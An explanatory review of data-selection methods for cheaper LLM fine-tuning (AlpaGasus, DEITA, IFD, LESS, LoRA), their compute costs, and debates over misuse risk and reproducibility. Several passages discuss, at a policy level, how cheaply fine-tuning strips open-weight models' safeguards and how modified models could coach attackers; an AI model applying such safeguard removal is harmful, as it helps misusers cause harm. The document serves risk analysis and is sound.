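# Cheaper fine-tuning through data selection: effects on misuse and reproducibility

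## How data selection makes fine-tuning cheaper

Data selection means training a model on a small, chosen part of a data collection instead of all of it. Developers use it mostly in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen data set. It lowers costs because training on a tenth of the examples takes roughly a tenth of the time. Some people worry that cheaper fine-tuning makes it easier to adapt openly released models for harmful uses. Others object that some selection methods rely on a company's closed model to pick the examples, which may leave results that nobody outside the company can check. How justified each concern is depends on what the methods do and which costs they lower.

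### Fine-tuning and open-weight models

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining sets them by making the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, says the leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Very few organisations can afford that. Many more can afford fine-tuning, because they can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, recommends this approach to anyone building an application today, but adds that updating every weight in a model with tens of billions of them still takes a great deal of computing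 power and energy.

Fine-tuning uses the same error signal as pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each token of the desired answer, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so the loss is high when the probabilities are low. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would raise the loss, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. In instruction tuning, which most of this literature studies, the examples are instructions paired with good responses. A recurring set is Alpaca, 52,002 pairs that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and used to fine-tune Meta's open-weight model LLaMA.

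In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim that far fewer examples are enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, taking 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit after screening for quality and variety, and writing or adapting the other 250 themselves. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a same-sized LLaMA fine-tuned on the full Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues' explanation, which they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

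A thousand general examples are a poor substitute for relevant ones when the aim is a particular skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on the LIMA set with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step question answering. The task-specific models did far better on their tasks. Yet when GPT-4o compared the answers to the mathematics problems, it rated the LIMA-style model's higher, even though many of them were wrong. A thousand general examples can evidently teach a model to answer in a way that readers like, which is what the original LIMA study measured.

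### The selection pipeline

Zhou and colleagues did much of their choosing by hand. The methods that followed automate it, and nearly all share one sequence of steps.

The developer starts with a candidate pool, which contains all the examples available for selection. A scorer, which can be a model or a formula, gives each example a number. The developer then either keeps every example that scores above a threshold, or ranks the pool and keeps as many of the top examples as the training budget allows. The developer trains on this selected subset in the same way as on the whole pool. An evaluation then compares the resulting model with one trained on the whole pool.

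Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state the goal formally in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*. From a pool X of n examples, a method π returns a subset of size m, and the best method is the one whose subset has the highest quality under some measure Q. Nobody can search for that subset directly, because each candidate subset would need its own training run. Methods instead use a scorer that takes less compute, and they differ mainly in what they use as the scorer.

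Some methods select data for one target task instead of general helpfulness. They score each candidate by its similarity to a query set, which is a handful of examples of the task. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) separates two decisions that earlier work tended to mix: how to represent an example as a list of numbers, and how to choose candidates using the resulting similarities. One rule takes the candidates with the highest similarity to any query. Another cycles through the queries, taking the nearest remaining candidate to each, so that no single query dominates the subset.

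Random sampling is the baseline for data selection methods. It needs no scorer and costs nothing, and it shows how much of a method's success comes from the pool containing more data than the model needs. Nayak and colleagues found that random subsets often match or outperform popular methods.

### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer to set up is somebody else's model. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of the response in every Alpaca example from 0 to 5 and explain each rating. It kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned LLaMA on them with Alpaca's own training script. ChatGPT is a proprietary scorer, meaning that outsiders can use it only through a company's paid interface and the company does not release its weights. Because the method scored each example alone, it did not account for the balance of the set.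 It unintentionally removed a larger share of the programming examples (88%) than of the whole pool (82%), and the resulting model showed no advantage in coding.

Paying for a rating of every example becomes expensive as the pool grows. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, had a pool of 300,000 and trained small models to imitate the ratings. Their method, DEITA, starts from 2,000 Alpaca examples. They had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex at every step, and then rank and score all six versions together, because it gave most examples similar scores when it rated them one at a time. The same procedure, applied to the responses, produced quality scores. Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters to predict the two scores, ran them over the whole pool, and ranked the examples by the product of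 their scores. They went down the list, skipping any example too similar to one already selected, until they had 6,000. Only the work on the initial 2,000 examples used the proprietary model, through the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (a snapshot is a dated version of a hosted model, offered under a fixed name).

A method can also do without an outside judge and consult the loss of the model that is about to be fine-tuned. This is the idea of Instruction-Following Difficulty, or IFD, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define for an instruction Q and an answer A as

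IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

where L(A | Q) is the model's average loss on the answer when it has the instruction in front of it, and L(A) is the loss on the same answer with no instruction. Suppose the loss on an answer is 2.0 without the instruction. If the instruction brings it down to 0.6, the ratio is 0.3, and the model already knows how to use that instruction. If the loss only falls to 1.8, the ratio is 0.9, and there is more to learn. A ratio above 1 means the instruction made the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two do not belong together, so the method discards the pair. Dividing by L(A) matters because some answers are hard to predict whatever the question.

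A base model follows instructions badly before fine-tuning, so Li and colleagues first gave it a "brief experience" by sorting the pool into 100 clusters and training the model for one pass on ten examples from each. Human judges then compared a model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca with one trained on the whole dataset. The 5% model won 49 of 100 comparisons and lost 26. But it scored only 36.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the model trained on everything scored 41.7.

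LESS, the method of Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, compares gradients. If g is the gradient of a candidate example and g′ that of an example from the target task, then one small training step of size η on the candidate changes the loss on the target by approximately

change in target loss ≈ −η (g′ · g)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on the candidate should help with the target. But gradients change during training in ways that depend on the data chosen, so the choice of data affects the gradients used to make it. To deal with this, Xia and colleagues first trained the model on a random 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples and saved it at four points. At each point they computed a gradient for every candidate, adjusted it for the commonly used training algorithm, and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. They compared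 only the gradients' directions, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection. They then added up each candidate's similarities over the four points and selected the top-scoring 5% of the pool.

This kind of similarity captures more than shared vocabulary. When the target was a single Bengali question-answering example, two simpler methods returned other Bengali texts from unrelated tasks. LESS returned an English example of the same kind of task, in which the model had to answer a question from a passage.

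All four methods date from 2023 and 2024, and methods derived from them are still in use. *PPL-Factory* (2026) scores examples by loss, using a rule that depends on the task and the budget. *HARP* (2026) estimates each example's value through training, and its leaner version used about 75 times fewer examples than full fine-tuning. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) replaces ranking with clustering. It divides the pool into one cluster for each example needed and takes one example from each, so that the subset covers the pool's whole range.

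*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the direct successor to LESS, reduces computation by using only the gradient of the model's last layer. That gradient depends on the model's final internal state and the gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual next token. Both are available as soon as the model has read the example, so nothing has to pass backwards through the network. *LESSER* reports using 9.7 times fewer arithmetic operations than LESS and 17.8 times less time. Part of the saving comes from skipping LESS's four warm-up checkpoints; compared with LESS using a single checkpoint, the new method is 4.4 times faster.

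### Saving arithmetic and saving memory

Each training example requires a certain number of operations, so selecting fewer examples reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data fixed and cut the number of examples by a factor of 5.6. Training time on four data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) fell from 80 minutes to 14, and the estimated rental cost fell from $27.31 to $4.78. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the cost fell from about $225 to $41.

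Those figures cover training alone. Scoring the data is a separate step that can take more compute than training. LESS took 48 hours on a single GPU to compute its gradients, and in experiments by Zhang and colleagues this step accounted for 97% to 99.7% of the operations in scoring and training combined. A developer can store the gradients and reuse them for many target tasks. Anyone who downloads a subset that somebody else has selected and published doesn't need to do any scoring.

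However, fine-tuning needs as much memory for a thousand examples as for a million, so data selection doesn't help someone whose hardware has too little memory for the model. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps in memory the weights, a gradient for each weight, and running averages that the training algorithm maintains, often at higher precision than the weights. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes more than 780 GB for a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters.

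Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, attacks the memory problem by leaving the original weights alone. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant, W stays frozen, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers; with 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the pair holds about 131,000. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3 but only three times less GPU memory. The gap between the two figures is easy to explain, since the frozen weights still have to sit in memory.

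Quantization shrinks those frozen weights by storing them with fewer bits. The version in *QLoRA* splits the weights into small blocks, scales each block by its largest value, and replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels, so four bits are enough to record it. Together with LoRA, this brought the 65-billion-parameter model under 48 GB, the capacity of one professional GPU. Quantization does not reduce the arithmetic because, as Dettmers and colleagues explain, the program converts the weights back to 16 bits each time it multiplies with them. LoRA does reduce the arithmetic, because it skips the gradients of the frozen matrices. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning.

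LoRA is now the standard way to fine-tune large models, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that individuals can tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on one consumer card with 24 GB. In measurements from *AQLoRA* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 19.1 GiB of memory with 16-bit LoRA and at about 10 GiB with quantization. A 14-billion-parameter model needs quantization to fit on a 24 GB card, because its 16-bit weights alone take 27.5 GiB. Quantized training of that model peaked at 12.4 GiB.

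The two savings therefore add up. LoRA reduces the memory a run needs, which determines whether it fits on a given machine, and data selection reduces the arithmetic, which determines how long the run takes. Data selection also keeps the data set small enough for LoRA to work well. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets and falls behind only when the data exceed the capacity of its small matrices. A selected subset of a few thousand examples is well within that limit.

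### What an outsider may want to repeat

Reproduction means repeating a documented procedure and getting the same result within a stated tolerance. With data selection, a researcher can try to reproduce the selected data, the trained model or the reported result, and reproducing one does not guarantee reproducing the others.

Reproducing the selection means running the scorer over the pool again and getting the same examples. This requires the same pool, scorer and threshold, as well as the same random draws, since both IFD and LESS begin by training on a sample. If the scorer is proprietary, the company must also still offer the same model, and that model must give the same ratings twice.

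If the authors have published the subset, as Liu and colleagues did, someone who only wants the trained model can skip this step and fine-tune the same base model with the same settings. The outcome still varies with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Over three seeds, the scores of models trained on LESS subsets had standard deviations from 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model and the test, so a sensible tolerance for differences in score has to be at least that wide.

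Reproducing a reported result, such as a test score or a share of comparisons won, requires the same evaluation. That evaluation can also depend on a closed model.

| Method | Closed model in the selection | Closed model as judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus, by Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT, for every example | GPT-4 |
| DEITA, by Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT, for 2,000 starting examples | GPT-4 |
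| IFD, by Li and colleagues | None | GPT-4 and ChatGPT |
| LESS, by Xia and colleagues | None | None; tests with fixed answers |

With IFD, an outsider can recompute the selection with open tools but still depends on OpenAI to repeat the headline comparison. Some newer work reduces this dependence. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) averages the verdicts of GPT-5.1, which is proprietary, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open-weight model included so that others can replicate the work if GPT-5.1 becomes unavailable.

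Results can also stay similar when different examples are selected. When Chen and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude 2 as the scorer, the filter kept about 8,000 examples instead of 9,229. The smaller of their two models, trained on those examples, still beat the version trained on all of Alpaca on three of four test sets. LESS and its successor rank individual examples differently, but the resulting models' scores differed by only 1.3 points on average across five tasks and four models.

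## The main views on misuse and on reproducibility

Some researchers expect cheaper fine-tuning to lead to more attacks. Others think it adds little to what attackers can already do but greatly helps everyone else. On reproducibility, critics say proprietary scorers make results expensive and hard to check, though a small, published data set may be easier to check than a large one. The papers on misuse are about cheap fine-tuning and open-weight models in general, so applying them to data selection requires a further inference.

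### Cheaper fine-tuning raises hazard

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed case for this view in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They start from a standard breakdown of risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and common the sources of harm are. Exposure is how much people come into contact with them, and vulnerability is how badly people suffer when they do. The paper makes a claim only about hazard. Risk could fall even as hazard rose if society became less vulnerable at the same time.

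Their survey of cost-cutting research covers better training algorithms, synthetic data, LoRA and similar methods, and quantization. It does not include data selection, but data selection fits their definition of cost reduction, which is any fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability.

The argument concerns actors who already want to do harm. Chan and colleagues use the example of small, non-state groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. Each group expects a benefit B from an attack, judged by its own standards, and a cost C, which includes the chance of failure or punishment. It attacks if B − C is above zero.

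The first premise is that B depends on a group's background motives, so cheaper fine-tuning does not change it. The second is that C falls, because a fine-tuned model can coach a group through work it could not otherwise do. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps the people trying to stop attacks, which raises C, but the third premise is that this effect is smaller than the first. The net benefit of attacking therefore rises across the whole class, and for some groups it goes from just below zero to above zero.

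To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack is worth 10 to each of three groups and would cost them 8, 11 and 20. Only the first group attacks. If cheaper fine-tuning takes 2 off every group's costs and better defence adds 0.5 back, the second group's cost falls to 9.5 and it attacks too. The third group's cost falls only to 18.5, so it still doesn't attack. Chan and colleagues claim only that, on balance, more actors will attack, though many still won't.

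Most of the argument concerns the second premise. Cheaper training directly helps a group that lacks only computing power. Other groups lack the expertise to write the fine-tuning code and find the data. Chan and colleagues think tutorials and free software have made the code a minor obstacle. Data is harder, and they distinguish between removing a model's safeguards and giving it a new capability. They think removing safeguards is extremely cheap and needs no rare data, but they are much less sure about adding capabilities. Some of the relevant knowledge is public, and a language model can explain academic work to a layperson, whereas asking a human expert might alert the police. But some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and never write it down, so no data set on the internet contains it.

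On the third premise, Chan and colleagues treat states as the most plausible defenders. To deter an attacker, a state has to identify the culprit and then impose a penalty. They argue that identification usually fails because the state lacks sensors in the right places, which a better model does not provide. When the difficulty is in processing information, a state can afford an expensive model anyway. Penalties run into jurisdictional problems when the harm crosses a border, and cheap fine-tuning does not solve those either.

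They concede that cheaper fine-tuning might help defenders find weaknesses in software before attackers do, so that there are more attacks but less harm in total. They call the balance between offence and defence substantially uncertain. The concession weakens the third premise more than they acknowledge, because that premise considers only defenders with plenty of money. A small software company or a volunteer who maintains a free program has about as little money as a small group of attackers, so a lower price helps these defenders as well as the attackers.

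Chan and colleagues also answer two objections. One is that pretraining keeps getting cheaper, so attackers will soon be able to build their own models and the price of fine-tuning will stop mattering. They take a published estimate from computer vision, that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every nine months, and apply it to a model that cost $100 million to train. The time t, in months, until the same model costs $1,000 satisfies

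100,000,000 × 0.5^(t/9) = 1,000

which gives about 150 months, or a little over 12 years. Society could use those years to prepare, for instance by developing broad antiviral drugs or stronger liability rules, and fine-tuning of downloadable models would let attackers skip the wait.

The other objection is that large companies also gain from cheaper methods, so small actors would be no better off relative to them. Chan and colleagues reply that large companies are short of people as well as computing power. OpenAI had 375 employees at the time, far fewer people than the open-source community, and a company of that size can pursue only a handful of projects at once, however cheap each one becomes.

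The paper also describes a risk that doesn't depend on malicious actors. Chan and colleagues expect people to share the cost of building models, either by training across many ordinary computers or by merging separately fine-tuned models. For example, if one person fine-tuned a model for a language and another fine-tuned one for a task, the merged model could do the task in that language. Most of the people involved would have legitimate aims, but some of the resulting models would be capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities. Such tests are slow and expensive because they often require outside experts in several fields. It would be hard to make a loose group of developers, who may be anonymous, pay for them, and an organisation that did the testing for them might not keep up. Chan and colleagues describe merging on this scale as highly speculative. Their concern about the number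 of untested models applies more simply to data selection, because making a single run cheaper lets more people produce modified models that nobody evaluates.

They wrote in 2023 that existing models did not seem useful for their chemical example, and that the argument applied better to the next generation, which has since arrived. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards protect models that a company controls. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only a few months in October 2026, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting.

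Bengio and colleagues also stress that releasing weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. So a new way to make fine-tuning cheaper applies to every open-weight model already in circulation, including those whose developers judged them safe when fine-tuning cost more.

Chan and colleagues say the hazards of cheaper fine-tuning have not yet materialised, and they call for research on when these hazards might. They do not conclude that fine-tuning should stay expensive, but they want ways to make a model hard to fine-tune for specific harmful tasks, or to remove dangerous knowledge from it before release.

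### The added risk is small and the benefits are large

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agree with much of this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They accept that developers cannot recall or monitor an open-weight model and that users can fine-tune its safeguards away, but they object to how earlier work measured the danger. In their view, showing that someone can misuse an open-weight model is not enough, because that person may be able to do the same harm with a closed model, a search engine or older software. They argue for measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is possible without it. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

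They applied their six-step framework for estimating marginal risk to two kinds of misuse. The table shows their findings as of February 2024.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
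| 2. Existing risk without open-weight models | Attackers have long had automated tools and need only one flaw | Photo editors and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders running the same tools | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Vast numbers of images, some from models fine-tuned to depict a particular person |
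| 5. Ease of defending | Defenders can use the models too, and have better access to their own systems | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | Released models stay in use whatever safeguards later ones have |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

In the image case, Kapoor and colleagues point out that once somebody has fine-tuned a model for this purpose and shared it, people with no expertise can use it easily. Only one person has to pay for the training, so cheaper fine-tuning would make no difference to the rest. This supports the view that training costs are not what holds most misusers back, although the evidence comes from a case where the added risk is considerable.

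The same reasoning can isolate the contribution of data selection. The fair comparison is between a misuser who fine-tunes an open-weight model on selected data and one who fine-tunes the same model, on the same machine, on an equal number of examples drawn at random:

marginal risk of data selection = risk with selected data − risk with random data

Nayak and colleagues found that random subsets often do at least as well as selected ones. Where that holds for a harmful task, selection makes almost no difference. People who hold this view can accept that fine-tuning is cheap, since they argue that it was already cheap without selection.

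Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show an increase in risk. Their paper does not prove that the risk is small either. They rated marginal risk as low in one narrow case, and they say that other cyber threats, such as writing malicious software, need separate analysis. Little seems to have changed since. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

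The low rating for software flaws is also out of date. It depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. In September, according to *Media Monitor*, the company argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk. The marginal risk may still be low, because defenders can use such models too, but a judgement made in early 2024 is no longer enough to show that.

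At least one developer has applied the marginal-risk test to its own product. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's decision to release the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company tested internally for a broad range of harms and had four outside organisations probe Inkling. It also ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst the models could do, as OpenAI had done for its gpt-oss models. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. Only the fine-tuning study addresses Chan and colleagues' argument, because a developer who tests a model only with its safeguards in place learns little about what a misuser could turn it into.

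Bengio and colleagues object to the choice of baseline because small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. If 20 successive releases each raised risk by 2%, the total would rise by almost half. Comparing a new model with the open-weight models already available makes this easy to miss, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The same could happen with methods for cheaper fine-tuning, where each one improves only slightly on the last. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

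The other half of this view is that cheap fine-tuning has benefits, many of which Chan and colleagues list themselves. It lets university labs and independent researchers study how models work and how to make them safer. Their example is the discovery of the "reversal curse", in which models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" failed to infer that B is A. Researchers could discover this only by fine-tuning. Some work is also impossible on closed models because of their filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated people's online behavior, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

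Speakers of smaller languages also benefit, because they can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, while a company is unlikely to make a separate version of its model for each of several hundred languages. Data selection could be especially useful to them, because targeted methods such as LESS need only a handful of examples of the task to search a large pool for useful training data. Bengio and colleagues add that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk missing out on AI's benefits altogether. Open weights also let hospitals and banks run and adapt a model on their own machines without sending confidential records to anyone.

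Finally, Chan and colleagues see a political benefit in cheap fine-tuning, which would let civil society groups build their own models, for example to check facts in the media. If only states and large corporations can adapt powerful models, they can use them to shape what the public believes.

These arguments became a public dispute in the summer of 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. An industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued that startups and universities need open weights, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It conceded that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and Anthropic was not among them. Anthropic's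 chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp*. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that open-weight models make more valuable, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, so both sides have a commercial interest. Their positions are closer than the dispute suggested, since both accept that open weights bring benefits and that some capabilities are dangerous. They disagree over whether wide access to those capabilities helps attackers or defenders more.

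### Proprietary scorers make results costly and hard to check

The objection to proprietary scorers has a substantial argument behind it, but it usually appears as a passing remark in papers that propose an alternative. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, write in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* that some quality-scoring methods depend on large or proprietary models, "raising cost and reproducibility issues". They cite AlpaGasus.

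Even when a paper publishes its prompt, threshold and candidate pool, readers can't compute the scores without the scorer. If the scorer is a formula applied to an open-weight model, they can download everything they need. If it is a closed model, every group that wants to check the work has to buy the ratings again. A researcher who wants to know whether the ratings are consistent has to buy them at least twice.

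Once a company has withdrawn a model, researchers can't rerun it even if they have the money. Kapoor and colleagues say that reproducing research requires continued access to specific models, and that companies have undermined this by regularly retiring closed ones. Chan and colleagues similarly say that users of companies' fine-tuning services may lose access to older models when newer ones come out. Even while a model is still available, it may rate the same example differently on a second run.

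Even readers who obtain the same scores may be unable to explain them, because researchers cannot examine a closed scorer's weights and rarely know what data its developer trained it on. Kapoor and colleagues warn that evaluations can give overoptimistic results when a model was trained on the test questions, and that outsiders need information about the training data to find out. Similarly, a scorer trained on the questions in a popular benchmark might give high ratings to examples that resemble them, which would inflate the selected subset's results on that benchmark. Filters on closed models could also distort the selection if they blocked ratings for certain examples or lowered them because of their subject. Nobody has shown that either problem affected AlpaGasus or DEITA, but critics complain that nobody outside the company is in a good position to rule them out.

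People who hold this view tend to ask for substitutes more than restrictions. Mirza and colleagues built their method almost entirely from small, dedicated scorers. They used one open-weight model to check each step of a mathematical solution and another to review code. To estimate difficulty, they tested 18 models on 20,000 examples and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict how likely an average model is to get an example wrong.

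The objection doesn't apply to IFD or LESS, which use no closed model to select data. The main finding can also hold up even if the selection can't be repeated. AlpaGasus still did well when Claude 2 replaced ChatGPT as the scorer, even though the filter kept fewer examples. That may be enough to support a claim such as "filtering by quality helps", but an auditor who wants to know why one company's model learned from a particular set of examples needs the scores themselves.

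### Selection can make checking easier

No single paper makes the opposite case in full, but it follows from results that several groups have reported. Data selection leaves an outsider much less training data to read and makes the training much cheaper to repeat, and open scorers can make the selection repeatable too.

Data selection greatly reduces reading time. At one minute per example, one person could read the 1,000 examples of the LIMA set in 17 hours. The 6,000 examples that DEITA selected would take 100 hours, all of Alpaca would take 867 hours, and DEITA's full candidate pool would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A small team could read the DEITA subset in a week, but nobody will read the full pool. This partly addresses a complaint by Kapoor and colleagues about open-weight models. They say that weights alone are not enough for several kinds of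 research, because understanding a model's biases means comparing them with those in its training data, which developers seldom release. A published subset fills this gap for fine-tuning, but not for pretraining.

Training on less data makes retraining proportionally cheaper. At the prices Chen and colleagues estimated, five runs on the AlpaGasus subset cost about $24, while one run on the whole of Alpaca costs $27. Because results vary with the random seed, five runs can show an outsider whether a reported score is typical or lucky, which one run cannot.

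Repeating the selection is harder when the original scorer is closed, but DEITA partly solves this. Liu and colleagues trained its open-weight scorers to imitate ChatGPT, and anyone can run them without paying OpenAI. Mirza and colleagues used the quality scorer for three of their seven task categories. They also examined the complexity scorer and found that it strongly favours long texts. Outsiders can find this kind of fault cheaply in an open scorer. To look for it in ChatGPT, they would have to buy thousands of ratings, and a later version might behave differently.

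Mirza and colleagues also tested how closely small models can match a large closed one. Their method sorts instructions into the seven categories, which include mathematics, coding and factual questions. They compared several models' labels with human labels on 80 questions from a standard test set. GPT-4o, the closed model, agreed with the humans 88% of the time. A classifier built on an open-weight model with 400 million parameters, and trained on a few hundred hand-picked examples per category, agreed 85% of the time. The gap is about two questions, which is too small to show that either one is better.

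Sorting questions by type is fairly easy, however, and judging answers is harder. The same team's open scorer for computer code was right about 70% of the time in a test on 1,000 sample solutions. Better training also cannot stop a scorer trained on ChatGPT's labels from learning ChatGPT's mistakes and preferences along with its good judgement. An outsider can rerun every step after the labelling, but can check the labels only by asking ChatGPT again or having people redo them.

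A published subset shows which examples the scorer kept but not which ones it rejected, so the full pool has to be public too. A reader who had only the AlpaGasus subset could not have discovered that the filter had removed an unusually large share of programming examples. Publishing a subset also helps misusers as well as auditors, because anyone who downloads it avoids the expense of scoring, whatever they plan to do with the model. A subset that happened to weaken safeguards would be as easy to copy as any other.

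### Where the views part

Both views on misuse assume that data selection makes fine-tuning substantially cheaper. If scoring the data pool uses up most of what the shorter training run saves, selection adds little to the hazard that Chan and colleagues describe, or to the benefits. The first questions are therefore how much selection really saves and who gets the savings.

The next disagreement is over what stops attackers. The argument that cheaper training increases misuse holds only if the price of training is the obstacle for some would-be attackers. A cheaper training run makes no difference to those who lack data, laboratory skills or a capable enough model to start from.

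Neither side says much about whether the choice of examples affects a model's safeguards. In *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of selection methods, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) expect selection to reduce noise, rebalance the data and speed up training. They also note that many quality filters remove harmful responses, which would make selected data safer than random data. But methods that choose examples for their effect on one target task do not account for anything else the model might lose, and according to the survey, most selection methods ignore bias and fairness. If selection weakens or protects safeguards, its effect on misuse depends on that change as well as on the lower price of fine-tuning.

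Reproducibility depends heavily on how stable proprietary scorers are. Small differences between runs might barely change the selected subset, or they might replace a large part of it. Reproducibility depends just as much on what an auditor needs to rerun. Someone who only wants to confirm a model's behaviour may need only the weights and the published subset, while someone investigating how a company chose its data also needs the pool and the scorer.

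The remaining question is how far the law can address misuse. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers can set conditions on the use of an open-weight model but have trouble enforcing them, and that malicious users can ignore them. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be responsible for harm when someone other than the developer has modified the model. Cheaper fine-tuning makes this question more pressing because it lets more people modify models, and a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power could miss most of them.

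## How much data selection saves

Training on 5% of a data set takes 5% of the computation needed to train on all of it, but scoring the examples to choose that 5% can take more computation than it saves. Scoring makes sense only if the chosen examples produce a better model than a random 5%, which requires no scoring.

### Counting the operations

A common approximation, which Pandia and colleagues use to estimate their own costs, counts two operations per parameter for every token a model reads (one multiplication and one addition). Training adds a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes about twice as many operations again. So

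training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs

scoring operations ≈ 2 × scorer parameters × tokens in the pool

where an epoch is one pass over the training data. The second formula covers a scorer that reads each example once, for instance to compute a loss. A scorer that writes out a rating and an explanation, as ChatGPT did for AlpaGasus, does further work for every token it writes.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters, a pool of 100 million tokens, three epochs and a subset of 5%.

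| Training data | Scoring | Training | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 0 | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | None |
| A random 5%, or a subset that someone else has published | 0 | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 20-fold |
| 5% chosen by a scorer with 8 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | About 6-fold |
| 5% chosen by a scorer with 70 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.47 × 10¹⁹ | None |

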